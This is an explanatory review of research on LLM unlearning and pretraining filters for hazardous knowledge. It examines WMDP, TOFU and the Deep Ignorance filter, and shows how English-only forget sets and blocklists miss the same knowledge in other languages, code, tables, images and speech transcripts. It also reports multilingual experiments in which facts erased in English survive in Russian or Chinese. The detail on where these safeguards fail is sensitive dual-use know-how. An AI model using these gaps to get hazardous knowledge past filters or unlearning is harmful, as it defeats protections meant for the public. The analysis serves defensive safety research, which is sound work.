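# What English-text forget sets miss: other languages, code, images and recorded speech

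## Forget sets, and the many forms one piece of knowledge can take

A large language model learns by predicting text, and some of what it learns is knowledge developers would rather it did not have, such as private details about people or techniques useful for building weapons. The two main remedies are unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the material, and pretraining filters, which remove the material from the corpus before training begins. Both require examples of what the model should not know, and most collections of such examples are English prose. The same knowledge also exists in other languages, program code, tables, pictures and recorded speech, and a growing number of experiments measure how much of it survives in those forms.

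### What a forget set is for

The forget set is the collection of documents or question-answer pairs that specifies what an unlearning method should remove. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, define the goal in the usual way, as a model that behaves as if it had been trained on all of its data except the forget set. A second collection, the retain set, holds material on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Without that check, a developer could stop the model from revealing the unwanted material by damaging it until it produced only gibberish.

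Retraining from scratch without the forget set would meet the definition exactly, but it costs too much for a large model. Unlearning methods therefore fine-tune the existing model, continuing its training briefly on a small set of examples. In small experiments, researchers can also train a retain-only reference model, one that never saw the forget set, for comparison. Suppose the original model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the reference model gives it 0.1 by guesswork, and the unlearned model gives it 0.3. Skow and colleagues divide the remaining gap (0.3 − 0.1) by the original gap (0.9 − 0.1) and call the result residual access. Here it is 0.25, so a quarter of what the original model gained from the forget set is still accessible.

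A filter needs examples too, because it has to recognise the documents it should drop. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a blocklist by having a language model extract technical terms from the papers in a published biology forget set. In the two-stage version of their filter, a document containing two or more of these terms goes to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, which decides whether to remove it. Documents with fewer terms skip the classifier, which saves computation. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the size of training corpora pushes developers towards keyword searches and other imperfect tools that need little computation.

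Both approaches rely on someone having found the right documents. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, name this as one of two problems in real-world unlearning, along with the forgetting itself, and set it aside by supplying a ready-made forget set. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied it directly in image classifiers trained on corrupted data. Their central quantity is the fraction of the bad data that the developer has identified, known in search as recall. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) explains that the unidentified part stays in the retain set, so a low fraction makes unlearning harder. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, even retraining from scratch failed when 80% of the bad data had been found.

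Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, think their method avoids this difficulty. They want to remove a whole field of knowledge using a limited sample of documents about it, and they use general Wikipedia text as the retain set so that the model does not relearn the field from it. Their position is close to that of Goel and colleagues, because a partial forget set can work if it represents the rest, and Goel and colleagues assume that the part the developer has found is a random draw from the whole. But a set of English research papers is far from a random draw from everything that teaches a subject, in every language and format, and neither argument shows that such a set is enough.

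### How the recurring methods work

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the words that actually come next. Gradient ascent instead adjusts the weights to increase the loss on the forget set, so that the correct answers become less and less likely. It has no built-in stopping point. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe the result as catastrophic collapse, in which the model keeps drifting from its starting point and ends up writing nonsense.

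Gradient difference uses a single objective that raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. The version that Maini and colleagues test draws one random retain example for every forget example.

Another group of methods borrows from preference training, the technique developers use to teach chatbots which of two replies people prefer. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns to favour a preferred reply over a rejected one to the same prompt. For unlearning, the preferred reply is some form of "I don't know" and the rejected one is the true answer. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, use DPO as their main method, partly because it discourages the model from making up a replacement for the forgotten answer.

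Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, keeps only the rejected reply. It starts out pushing as hard as gradient ascent but eases off as the answer becomes less likely than it was in the original model, which slows the collapse. If *r* is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability, the strength of the push is 2*r*/(1 + *r*) at the simplest setting of the method's one adjustable parameter. The strength falls from 1 at the start, when *r* is 1, to a fifth when the probability has dropped to a ninth of its original value.

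SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and uses the answer's current likelihood instead, averaged over its length. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the original model is a poor reference because it had learned some facts much better than others, so NPO wastes training on facts the model had barely learned. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) objects that without the comparison, SimNPO often makes the model drift from the original and lose general ability.

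Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), from Li and colleagues, targets a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, rather than its answers. At one chosen layer, RMU pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a fixed random direction and makes them much larger than usual, so that later layers can make little use of them. It keeps the activations for retain-set text close to their original values.

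These objectives act on particular strings of text, and none contains a term for the fact itself. Whether the change reaches the same fact in another wording or language depends on how the model has stored that fact.

### The two tests most studies use

TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, 4,000 in all. Maini and colleagues generated the pairs with GPT-4 after choosing attributes such as each author's birthplace and genre. Without these preset attributes, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth dates in the 1970s and often used the words "echoes" and "whispers" in their book titles. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. To check whether the model has lost other knowledge, they ask it about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts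 about the world.

The benchmark's main measure of forgetting compares the unlearned model with the retain-only reference model. For each question, it takes the ratio of each model's probability for several wrong answers to its probability for a reworded correct answer. A statistical test then checks whether the two models' ratios could have come from the same distribution. If the test shows no significant difference, the forgetting counts as good.

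TOFU is useful because its facts are planted and concern invented authors, so experimenters know exactly which text taught the model about them and in which language. The original is entirely in English, and both Xiang and Skow translated it so that they could vary the language of learning, of forgetting and of questioning separately. Planted facts are somewhat less realistic, however. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) contrasts them with knowledge that a model acquired in its general training, where nobody can list the documents responsible.

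The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) tests knowledge of that second kind. Specialists wrote its 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions are a "proxy" because they cover the precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge rather than the hazardous knowledge itself, and experts removed anything they judged sensitive. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. An unlearning method does well if it brings a model's score near that level while its scores on general exams stay about the same.

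In TOFU, the forget set is the same text from which the model learned the information it should forget. In WMDP, it is a collection of biology papers and material from the code-hosting site GitHub on the same subjects as the test questions, and the unlearning method never sees the questions themselves. Li and colleagues ran unlearning only for biology and cybersecurity because they doubted that the benefits in chemistry would outweigh the damage to general ability. O'Brien and colleagues found that three language models could each answer about a third of the multiple-choice biology questions from the options alone, so a score above 25% need not mean that hazardous knowledge remains.

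### One recipe in six forms

Suppose a developer wants a model not to know how to make a certain loaf of bread. The recipe takes 500 g of flour, 350 g of water, 10 g of salt and 5 g of yeast. The dough rests for 90 minutes, then for another 45 after shaping, and bakes for 35 minutes at 230 °C. The developer uses a blocklist of four English words, *flour*, *yeast*, *dough* and *knead*, and flags any document in a corpus that contains at least two of them. The recipe appears in the corpus in six forms.

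| Form | What the file contains | Blocklist terms | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English paragraph | "Knead 500 g of flour with 350 g of water, 10 g of salt and 5 g of yeast. Leave the dough for 90 minutes, shape it, wait another 45, then bake for 35 minutes at 230 °C." | 4 | Yes |
| Russian paragraph | «Замесите тесто из 500 г муки, 350 г воды, 10 г соли и 5 г дрожжей. Оставьте его на 90 минут, сформуйте буханку, подождите ещё 45 минут и выпекайте 35 минут при 230 °C.» | 0 | No |
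| Short script | `def mix(f): return f, 0.70*f, 0.02*f, 0.01*f` followed by `rest = [90, 45]; oven = (35, 230)` | 0 | No |
| Table | Columns headed Flour, Water, Salt, Yeast, Rest 1, Rest 2, Bake; one row reading 100%, 70%, 2%, 1%, 90 min, 45 min, 35 min at 230 °C | 2 | Yes, just |
| Labelled diagram | An image file in which the ingredients, weights and times appear as lettering inside the picture | 0 | No |
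| Video transcript | "so you need five hundred of flower with three fifty water ten salt and five of east leave the doe ninety minutes shape it another forty five then thirty five in the oven at two thirty" | 0 | No |

The search finds two of the six, a recall of one third. Some of the results depend on small choices of wording. The search would have found the script if the programmer had named the variables `flour` and `yeast`, and it would have missed the table if the table's author had abbreviated one heading. A human reader can recover the recipe from the transcript at once, but the search misses it because the speech-recognition software replaced *knead*, *flour*, *yeast* and *dough* with ordinary English words that sound the same or nearly the same. The software also spelled out the numbers, so a search for "500 g" fails too.

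A serious search would do better than one using a four-word list. The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues built has 6,178 terms, including Latin species names and laboratory codes. Russian or Chinese authors may well leave these in the Latin alphabet, so the list could catch some foreign-language papers by luck. It would miss text in an image unless someone extracted that text first. A better classifier at the second stage would not recover the four missed files, because the blocklist would never pass them on.

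### Missing documents and surviving knowledge

The developer may need a better search, as the table suggests, but that is only part of the problem. The claim that forget sets leave out material in other languages and formats is about documents, and a researcher can check it by opening the collection and counting. A separate claim is that knowledge a model has forgotten in one form stays reachable through another. Checking that requires questioning an unlearned model.

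Either can be true without the other. Suppose a model has read only the English paragraph, and the forget set contains that paragraph, so nothing is missing from the set. The developer unlearns the recipe with English questions and answers, and the model can no longer say in English how much water the loaf needs. A user then asks in Russian, and the model answers 350 g. It never saw a Russian recipe, but a multilingual model can often express in one language what it learned in another, and training that makes the English answer improbable need not make the Russian one improbable. Xiang and Skow both tested this by teaching models invented facts in one language and then unlearning them in that language. Skow and colleagues found that the models could still retrieve the facts in many other languages, though in Xiang's models much less of the knowledge taught in English was reachable in other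 languages even before unlearning.

If a model has read both the English and the Russian paragraphs but the forget set contains only the English one, the omission does no harm as long as forgetting in English carries over completely to Russian. A pretraining filter can't benefit from such carryover, because the model learns from whatever the filter misses. It may then answer an English question with a recipe it learned from the Russian page.

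If the filter missed the Russian page, the developer needs a search that covers Russian. But if the training data contained the fact only in English, there are no more documents to find, and the developer would have to write Russian forget examples or find a method that removes the fact in whatever language a user asks for it.

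## What existing forget sets and filters contain

The best-documented forget sets for hazardous knowledge are the biology and cybersecurity collections that Li and colleagues assembled for WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues built their pretraining filter from the biology collection, and researchers who make forget sets in other ways compare theirs against both collections. Later work is therefore likely to lack whatever these two collections leave out.

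### The WMDP documents

Li and colleagues took the biology set from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, including the papers that specialists used to write the benchmark's questions. O'Brien and colleagues count 24,453 papers in it and another 66,360 in a companion retain set on general biology. The set's description doesn't mention a language, but the technical terms that O'Brien and colleagues extracted from it are English phrases, Latin names and laboratory codes, so the papers are almost certainly in English. They are also nearly all of one genre, which O'Brien and colleagues call a limitation because the same knowledge could appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions.

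Because the papers overlap with the questions, the forget set matches the test more closely than a developer could expect elsewhere. Someone who is worried about a field but has no list of questions can't know which papers matter.

For the cybersecurity set, Li and colleagues searched GitHub with about twenty short English phrases. They then had a language model, Mixtral, rate each passage from 0 to 10 for how much detailed technical content it held, and kept those that scored 9 or higher. The rating instructions counted code as well as explanation, so this set is less purely prose than the biology set. But Mixtral only rated passages that the English keyword search had found, and that search would probably have missed scripts without English comments, such as those with comments in Chinese.

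Li and colleagues also released forget sets for economics, law and physics, made from openly licensed textbooks. They split the books into paragraph-length pieces and left out most equations and exercises, which are a large part of what a physics textbook teaches. In their own test, unlearning with an early version of their method still lowered a model's accuracy on multiple-choice physics questions from 38.8% to 22.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The test did not measure whether the model could still write out the equations.

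### How much of the test the documents cover

In *SHRED* (2026), Hu, Rostami and colleagues checked whether the forget set contained the answers to the benchmark's questions. They took the words of seven or more characters from each correct answer, dropped the common ones, and searched the forget set for the rest. They found at least one of these words for 92.9% of the 1,273 biology questions, but for only 46.1% of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions.

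Many of these matches are accidents. Hu and colleagues read the first five cybersecurity matches and judged one genuine. In one of the others, the answer contained the word "special", describing a character in a password, and the matching document contained "specially" in a passage about computer memory. In another, the shared word was "address", which meant a memory location in the question and a network device's identifier in the document. Hu and colleagues estimate that the documents actually cover 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions.

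Five matches from the top of a list are too few to support such a narrow estimate. One success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%, so real coverage could be close to zero or as high as a third. The biology figure is uncertain too, because Hu and colleagues read none of its matches.

The method can also undercount because it ignores answers that consist of short words or numbers. Some cybersecurity questions require working out what a given program outputs, and no document could be expected to contain the answer.

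Even so, low coverage makes one of Li and colleagues' results harder to interpret. The early version of their method lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%. If the documents contained only a fraction of the knowledge the questions test, the unlearning affected much more than the documents' content, as Li and colleagues intended. Hu and colleagues offer the less favorable explanation that such methods disrupt a model's reasoning about the subject, wherever its knowledge came from. Their own method, SHRED, which suppresses the most informative words in each forget document, lowered the cybersecurity score by only about 3 to 5 points.

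All of this concerns English questions and documents found with English words. If a forget set doesn't fully cover its own test in English, there is little reason to assume that it covers other languages.

### The Deep Ignorance filter, step by step

O'Brien and colleagues described their filter, in August 2025, in enough detail to trace how the WMDP papers shaped each stage.

O'Brien and colleagues began with 15,231 of the biology papers. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to list scientific terms in each paper that were unlikely to appear in general text, and then to confirm that each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. They counted how often each term occurred in forget-set papers and in general biology papers, and kept it only if at least 40% of those occurrences were in the forget-set papers. This left the list of 6,178 terms. Only terms that appeared in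 the research papers could enter the list, so it lacks Russian names for techniques and any nicknames that lecturers use but authors avoid.

Requiring a document to contain two of these terms reduces false alarms, but it also makes long documents more likely to match than short ones. A research paper has thousands of words in which a second listed term could appear, while a table or a forum answer may have fifty. About 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase met the requirement.

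The classifier in the two-stage version was a fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model. It read each document in chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little, so they set the threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A smaller Llama model rewrote every forget-set paper three times, each time as a lecture transcript, an exam or an article, so that the classifier would depend less on research papers. These rewrites make up about two thirds of the classifier's 67,517 positive training examples. Another 6,485 are web pages that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled as relevant.

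The rewriting widened only the second stage, which a real lecture without the listed terms never reaches. The web pages have the same weakness, because they came from documents that the blocklist had already flagged. A transcript invented by a language model is also likely to be tidier than a real one, because the model is unlikely to misspell technical terms the way speech-recognition software does.

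The filter can catch some text in other languages because its blocklist includes Latin names and codes, and because many foreign journals print English abstracts, which could easily contain two listed terms. O'Brien and colleagues print a random sample of 100 terms from the list. By a rough count, about a quarter are names or codes that would stay the same in translation, such as *Aedes albopictus*, the tiger mosquito, and S100A8, a human gene. Most of the rest are English expressions that a translator would replace, such as "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine". The abstracts help only with research papers, which the filter already handles best. It would catch a Russian lecture or forum post only if the text contained two of the names or codes that stay the same.

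O'Brien and colleagues' main corpus was an English-language web collection of about 410 million documents, so their filter had few documents in other languages to miss. Its results are good evidence about English text but almost none about a multilingual corpus.

The results on English text are strong. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data and gave them two tests. The first used the 868 WMDP biology questions that remained after the researchers removed those that other models could answer from the options alone. The second was a cloze test, in which the model judged each possible answer without seeing the others.

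| Filter used | Multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added in both training phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

On the cloze version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They also resisted relearning the knowledge during up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, that is more than ten times better than earlier safeguards added after training. But the filtered models could still use the information when a prompt contained it, so a filter does not protect against a document that a user or a search tool supplies.

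### What the 98% recall figure measures

O'Brien and colleagues report that the blocklist found 98.02% of the relevant documents in one test set and 98.21% in a larger one. They infer that the filter probably removes the vast majority of relevant documents, but that inference depends on which documents were in the test sets.

The smaller set had 9,782 relevant documents, made up of 2,444 papers from the WMDP collection and 7,338 rewrites of such papers. The blocklist's recall was 98.02%, so it found about 9,588 of them. For the larger set, O'Brien and colleagues added 1,027 relevant web pages, bringing the total to 10,809. Recall was then 98.21%, or about 10,615 documents. That is 1,027 more than before, so the blocklist must have found essentially every added page. This was almost guaranteed, because the pages came from documents that the blocklist had already flagged.

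The web pages therefore add no information about recall. The only remaining evidence is a test on papers from the collection that supplied the blocklist's terms and on a language model's versions of those papers. The test shows that the blocklist works on new papers of the same kind, but not how many relevant pages it missed on the ordinary web.

The cloze results give some indirect evidence of how much relevant English text the blocklist missed. If it had missed a large amount, the filtered models would probably have learned some of it and scored above chance. But these models were fairly small and were trained on about 550 billion tokens. A larger model might learn more from the documents the blocklist missed.

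Measuring recall on the web directly would require reading documents that the blocklist did not flag, and the main training phase had about 375 million of them. If one in 100,000 were relevant, the filter would have missed about 3,750 documents, but a reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged documents chosen at random would probably find none.

A high figure for one kind of document can also hide a low figure overall. The following calculation is hypothetical, and nobody has measured its inputs. Suppose that a filter finds 98% of relevant documents in English prose and 10% of all other relevant documents, which include foreign text, code, tables and transcripts. If *s* is the share of relevant documents that are English prose, overall recall is 0.98*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*). For 1,000 relevant documents, the results are:

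| English prose | Everything else | Found in English prose | Found elsewhere | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 882 | 10 | 89.2% |
| 600 | 400 | 588 | 40 | 62.8% |
| 300 | 700 | 294 | 70 | 36.4% |

In the middle row, the filter misses 372 documents, 360 of which are not English prose. Catching all the English prose would raise overall recall only to 64%. Raising recall on the other documents from 10% to 50% would bring overall recall to 78.8%.

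Developers care about which facts a filter removes, but recall measures the share of relevant documents it finds, and the two can differ a great deal. If each fact appears in five documents and the filter finds each document independently with a probability of 62.8%, it will remove all five copies of a fact only about one time in ten. A model may need several copies to learn a fact, so it would not necessarily learn everything in the documents that remain. But many missed documents are still a concern even if they only repeat familiar facts, because models learn through repetition.

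### Forget sets written by language models

A developer who has trouble finding documents for a forget set can have a language model write them. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, starting with only the name of a field. GPT-4o-mini divides the field into 10 subfields and lists 800 topics across them, written for four kinds of reader, from elementary school pupils to PhD students. It then writes five short textbook chapters on each topic. Zhu and colleagues split the 4,000 chapters into sentences and use the 20,000 longest as the forget set.

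Zhu and colleagues compared this textbook set with the WMDP collections on two models and three unlearning methods, in both biology and cybersecurity. Their score is the average of the percentage fall in accuracy on the WMDP questions and the percentage change on general tests, which is usually negative. The WMDP documents scored higher in nine of the twelve comparisons, though often by very little. Their largest lead was with RMU on Llama 3 8B, where the WMDP papers reduced biology accuracy from 71% to 28% and the textbook set reduced it only to 49%. In one cybersecurity comparison the textbook set scored far higher, because unlearning with the WMDP documents severely damaged the model's mathematical ability.

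Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini pick relevant passages out of large existing corpora. This did worse than the textbook set in most comparisons. Other researchers had scraped a cybersecurity set and filtered it by simple rules such as length or keywords, and that set did worse still. Unlearning with this set, using RMU on a Mistral model, cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 50% to under 5%.

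The synthetic approach removes the need for a search and may not need the original documents either. When Zhu and colleagues made a model forget the Harry Potter novels, the textbook chapters worked better than excerpts from the books. They found that variety in the text mattered, but the pipeline varies only the subject and the reader's level. Every document is a textbook chapter, and keeping the longest sentences favours prose over tables and code. A developer could ask for chapters in Russian, or for scripts, but experiments would be needed to show whether that helps.

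### When the forget set and the model's knowledge differ

A synthetic forget set reflects what its writer knows, which may differ from what the target model has learned. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, studied the consequences of such a mismatch for personal information. They took 20 invented authors from TOFU and divided 15 facts about each into three groups of five: facts the model had learned and was asked to forget, facts it had learned but the request left out, and facts it had never learned but a request might include anyway.

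Kim and colleagues first asked whether using gradient ascent to forget the requested facts also removed the omitted ones. A gradient ascent step of size η on a forget set *F* changes the loss on another set *D* by approximately η⟨*g*<sub>F</sub>, *g*<sub>D</sub>⟩. Here *g*<sub>F</sub> and *g*<sub>D</sub> are the gradients, the directions in which changing the weights raises each loss fastest. The inner product is large when these directions are similar, so forgetting spreads from *F* to *D*. It is close to zero when they are unrelated, and the loss on *D* barely changes. To separate this spread from general damage, Kim and colleagues subtracted the change in loss on facts about other authors.

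Over 60 steps, the model's average probability for the requested answers fell from 0.995 to 0.31. It fell to 0.62 for the omitted answers about the same authors and to 0.66 for answers about other authors, so the omitted answers were affected only slightly more than answers about other authors.

Adding facts that the model had never learned caused a different problem. The probability of the requested answers ended at about the same level, 0.29, but that of answers about other authors now fell to 0.41. Kim and colleagues explain that the gradient for an unknown fact doesn't act on a particular memory, so it overlaps broadly with everything else. Adding every document on a subject in every language to a forget set could therefore damage other knowledge if some of the documents contain facts the model never learned. Adding translations of facts it knows should carry less of this risk.

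The result on omitted facts does not show whether forgetting a fact in one language removes it in others. An English sentence and its Russian translation state the same fact, so their gradients might overlap much more than those for separate facts, such as an author's birthplace and genre. Kim and colleagues also used plain gradient ascent for this test, without a retain set to limit the general damage.

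One method builds the forget set from the model's own answers. Researchers prompt the model for facts about a person, break the answers into simple statements, prompt for further details, and keep the statements that the model repeats consistently. This requires no access to the training data, so a fact that the model learned from a French web page can enter the set if the model states it in English. But English prompts may miss facts that the model would give only in answer to a French question.

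In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) test the choice of documents as a separate task. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, gives a "curator" a general request to stop a model from reproducing a song or book word for word, which the curator must turn into a set of documents. Jha and colleagues tried two common ways of finding these documents. One was exact text matching, and the other was BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The resulting forget sets had very different effects across models and unlearning algorithms, and did not selectively suppress the chosen works.

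Matching words is a reasonable way to find songs and books, since the aim is to stop the model from repeating those words. It is much less suited to finding knowledge in other languages, because a document and its translation may share little beyond names and numbers. If retrieval works poorly even for songs and books, better search alone may not produce a good forget set.

### What developers disclose about their filters

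Unlike research collections, the filters behind widely used models are mostly closed to inspection. O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that developers including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but that none had given precise details of what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how well it worked.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 briefly describes their training data. It lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data as sources, and reports "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". It does not mention the languages, file formats or subjects involved, so an outsider cannot tell whether the classifiers work only in English or only on prose. Fable 5, the public model, has additional safeguards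 against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, but the two models share the same weights, so the difference between them does not come from data filtering.

*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open multilingual model, lists the nine languages in which its developers filtered web text for toxicity: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. They trained a separate classifier for each language and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), a study of the same training data, adds that the developers left text in low-resource languages (those with little available data) as it was.

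The Apertus report makes clear that its toxicity filter did not cover Russian. The filter targeted toxic language rather than hazardous knowledge. Although it removed the same share of documents in each language it covered, its classifiers may have found a larger share of the toxic documents in some languages than in others.

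## Experiments that teach a model invented facts and erase them in one language

Researchers invent facts, teach them to a model in one language, and then try to remove them in another. This tests whether unlearning in English also removes what a model learned from documents in other languages.

### The design

The results of these experiments can depend on which language is used to teach the model a fact, which is used to erase it, and which is used to test the model afterward. Suppose experimenters teach a model, only in German, that an invented novelist won a certain prize. They then run an unlearning method on an English question and answer about the prize, and ask the model about it in German. If the model still names the prize, unlearning in English did not remove the fact learned in German. An English question could wrongly suggest that it did, because the model may now fail to answer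 it, or may never have been able to.

For that reason, experimenters ask every question both before and after unlearning and look at the change. The languages in the forget set are the source languages. A held-out language is one that experimenters use to question the model but leave out of the forget set. Transfer of unlearning is how much the forgetting in a source language also shows up in a held-out one.

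### Sentences and fake news

Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, tested whether unlearning transfers between languages, but did not first teach their models anything new. They took 32 sentences from a benchmark that has the same sentences in about 200 languages, and made BLOOM, an open multilingual model, unlearn the English versions. They measured memorisation accuracy, the share of tokens that match the model's top guess given the preceding text. It hardly changed in the other languages. They concluded that unlearning in one language does not transfer to others, and designed a method, LingTea, that unlearns in many languages at once.

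The result is weaker evidence about knowledge than it seems. Before unlearning, the largest BLOOM model tested correctly predicted 35.8% of the English tokens in the forget sentences and 36.6% in separate test sentences, so it showed no special memory of the sentences it then had to forget. In effect, the experiment tested whether a model trained to mispredict an English sentence also mispredicts its translation, which shares its meaning but few of its words.

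In *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, later published at EMNLP 2025, Lu and Koehn (2024) planted new information in language models. They took summaries of 100 real news stories and added a false claim to each, for instance that works in a museum's AI exhibition contained subliminal messages. GPT-4o expanded the summaries into 10,000 true articles and 2,000 fake ones. Lu and Koehn then fine-tuned nine copies of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on both sets of articles. The true articles were always in English, while the fake ones were in a different language for each copy: English, four high-resource languages (German, French, Chinese and Russian) and four low-resource languages (Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian). The setup imitates a developer whose filter works only in English.

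The fake claims spread to other languages, though unevenly. The copy of the model trained on them in Hausa repeated them in 82 of 100 answers to Hausa questions but in at most 11 in any other language. Lu and Koehn state that every copy repeated at least 20 of the claims in English, which doesn't fit the Hausa copy's maximum of 11 outside Hausa.

For unlearning they used gradient difference on newly written articles about the same stories, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer still contained the fake claim. When the copy had read the fakes in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the fake answers, whatever the language of the question. The results were much worse when the fakes had come in another language:

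| Language of the forget articles | Asked in English | Asked in the language of the fakes | Other high-resource languages | Other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | Smaller fall, sometimes a rise |
| Language of the fakes | +11% | −97% | Little change | −84% |
| Twenty unrelated languages | +30% | Not given separately | +25% | +117% |
| Half English, half language of the fakes | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone |

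English unlearning worked better for questions in high-resource languages than for questions in low-resource ones. To find out why, Lu and Koehn checked which language the model answered in. Before unlearning, 62% of its answers to high-resource questions about a fake story were wholly or partly in English. Its answers to low-resource questions were more often in the language of the fake articles. Lu and Koehn infer that for high-resource questions the model draws on a version of the claim already transferred into English, which English unlearning can affect, while for low-resource questions it draws on something closer to the original text.

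General damage to the model may explain part of the pattern. Lu and Koehn repeated the procedure on the chat version of Llama 3 and gave it translated mathematics and science questions. Unlearning in the language of the fakes cut its accuracy from 92% to 67% in English, from 77% to 30% in Chinese and from 30% to 7% in Hausa. A model that has lost that much ability will repeat fewer fake claims in Hausa because less of its Hausa makes sense, so the 84% fall may overstate how much the model forgot. The mixture of English and the language of the fakes left accuracy almost unchanged, which makes its success the most convincing result in the study.

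The increases in fake answers in twenty other languages after unlearning are more puzzling. Lu and Koehn describe them as information pushed behind language barriers, but they measured only the model's answers, which don't show that anything moved inside it. The 117% rise also started from low counts, so it may amount to few extra answers.

A developer using the successful mixture has to know which language the model learned from. Lu and Koehn suggest looking at perplexity, which is low when a text resembles what the model was trained on. In the copy trained on the fakes in Armenian, Armenian questions and answers about them had a perplexity of 4.3, compared with 16.0 in the original model. The English versions had a perplexity of 15.6, compared with 17.4. The difference is clear, but to run this check the developer must have the claim in writing and translate it into every suspected language.

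### What English unlearning does to a fact learned in another language

In June 2026, Xiang and colleagues varied the languages used for teaching, erasing and questioning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the 200 invented TOFU authors in English, Chinese, German, Russian or Turkish. They then used DPO to make each model forget two of these authors (40 question-and-answer pairs) in one of the five languages, and asked about them in all five.

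Xiang and colleagues had another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 by judging whether it and the correct answer imply each other. For a developer with an English forget set, the most important rows are those in which the model unlearns the facts in English and is then questioned in the language in which it learned them. Xiang and colleagues repeated the test once with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

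| Language of teaching and questioning | Qwen: score before | Qwen: change after English unlearning | Qwen: change after unlearning in the language of teaching | Gemma: score before | Gemma: change after English unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 ± 3 | −90 ± 3 | 97 | −94 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 ± 8 | −95 ± 1 | 91 | −83 |
| German | 90 | −41 ± 8 | −86 ± 2 | 95 | −79 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 ± 3 | −90 ± 7 | 90 | −60 |
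| Chinese | 82 | 0 ± 7 | −77 ± 2 | 91 | −42 |

Unlearning in English almost completely erased the facts that Qwen had learned in English. It removed about half of the score for facts learned in Turkish or German, a tenth for Russian and, on average, nothing for Chinese. Unlearning in the language of teaching worked well in every case, so the facts taught in Russian and Chinese were not unusually hard to forget. The English forget set was also a complete translation of the text used to teach the facts, so missing documents do not explain the differences.

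If a real model behaves like this one, an English forget set will do very little to remove facts the model learned from Russian or Chinese documents. A developer who tested only in English would miss the problem, because the English scores start low and fall close to zero. For facts taught in Russian, Qwen's score on English questions fell from 12 to 2 after English unlearning, while its score on Russian questions was still about 85. For facts taught in Chinese, the English score fell from 8 to 3 and the Chinese score stayed at 82.

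Transfer in the other direction was also weak. When Qwen had learned the facts in English, unlearning them in German, Turkish or Russian lowered its English score by only 13 to 17 points. Unlearning them in Chinese lowered it by 7 ± 9 points, which is consistent with no effect.

#### Why Turkish and not Chinese

Xiang and colleagues chose the five languages to separate the effects of script and language family. German shares both with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian only the family, and Chinese neither. They conclude that both matter and that transfer is strongest between languages that share both. In the table, however, unlearning in English affected Turkish at least as much as German, and both far more than Russian, so script looks more important than family here.

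The spelling of names may be part of the reason. An author's name is usually spelled much the same in German or Turkish as in English, but a translator may write it in Cyrillic for Russian or in Chinese characters for Chinese. The English forget set would then contain the spelling that prompts the model to recall the fact in German or Turkish, but not the one that prompts it in Russian or Chinese. An experiment that kept every name in Latin letters could test this.

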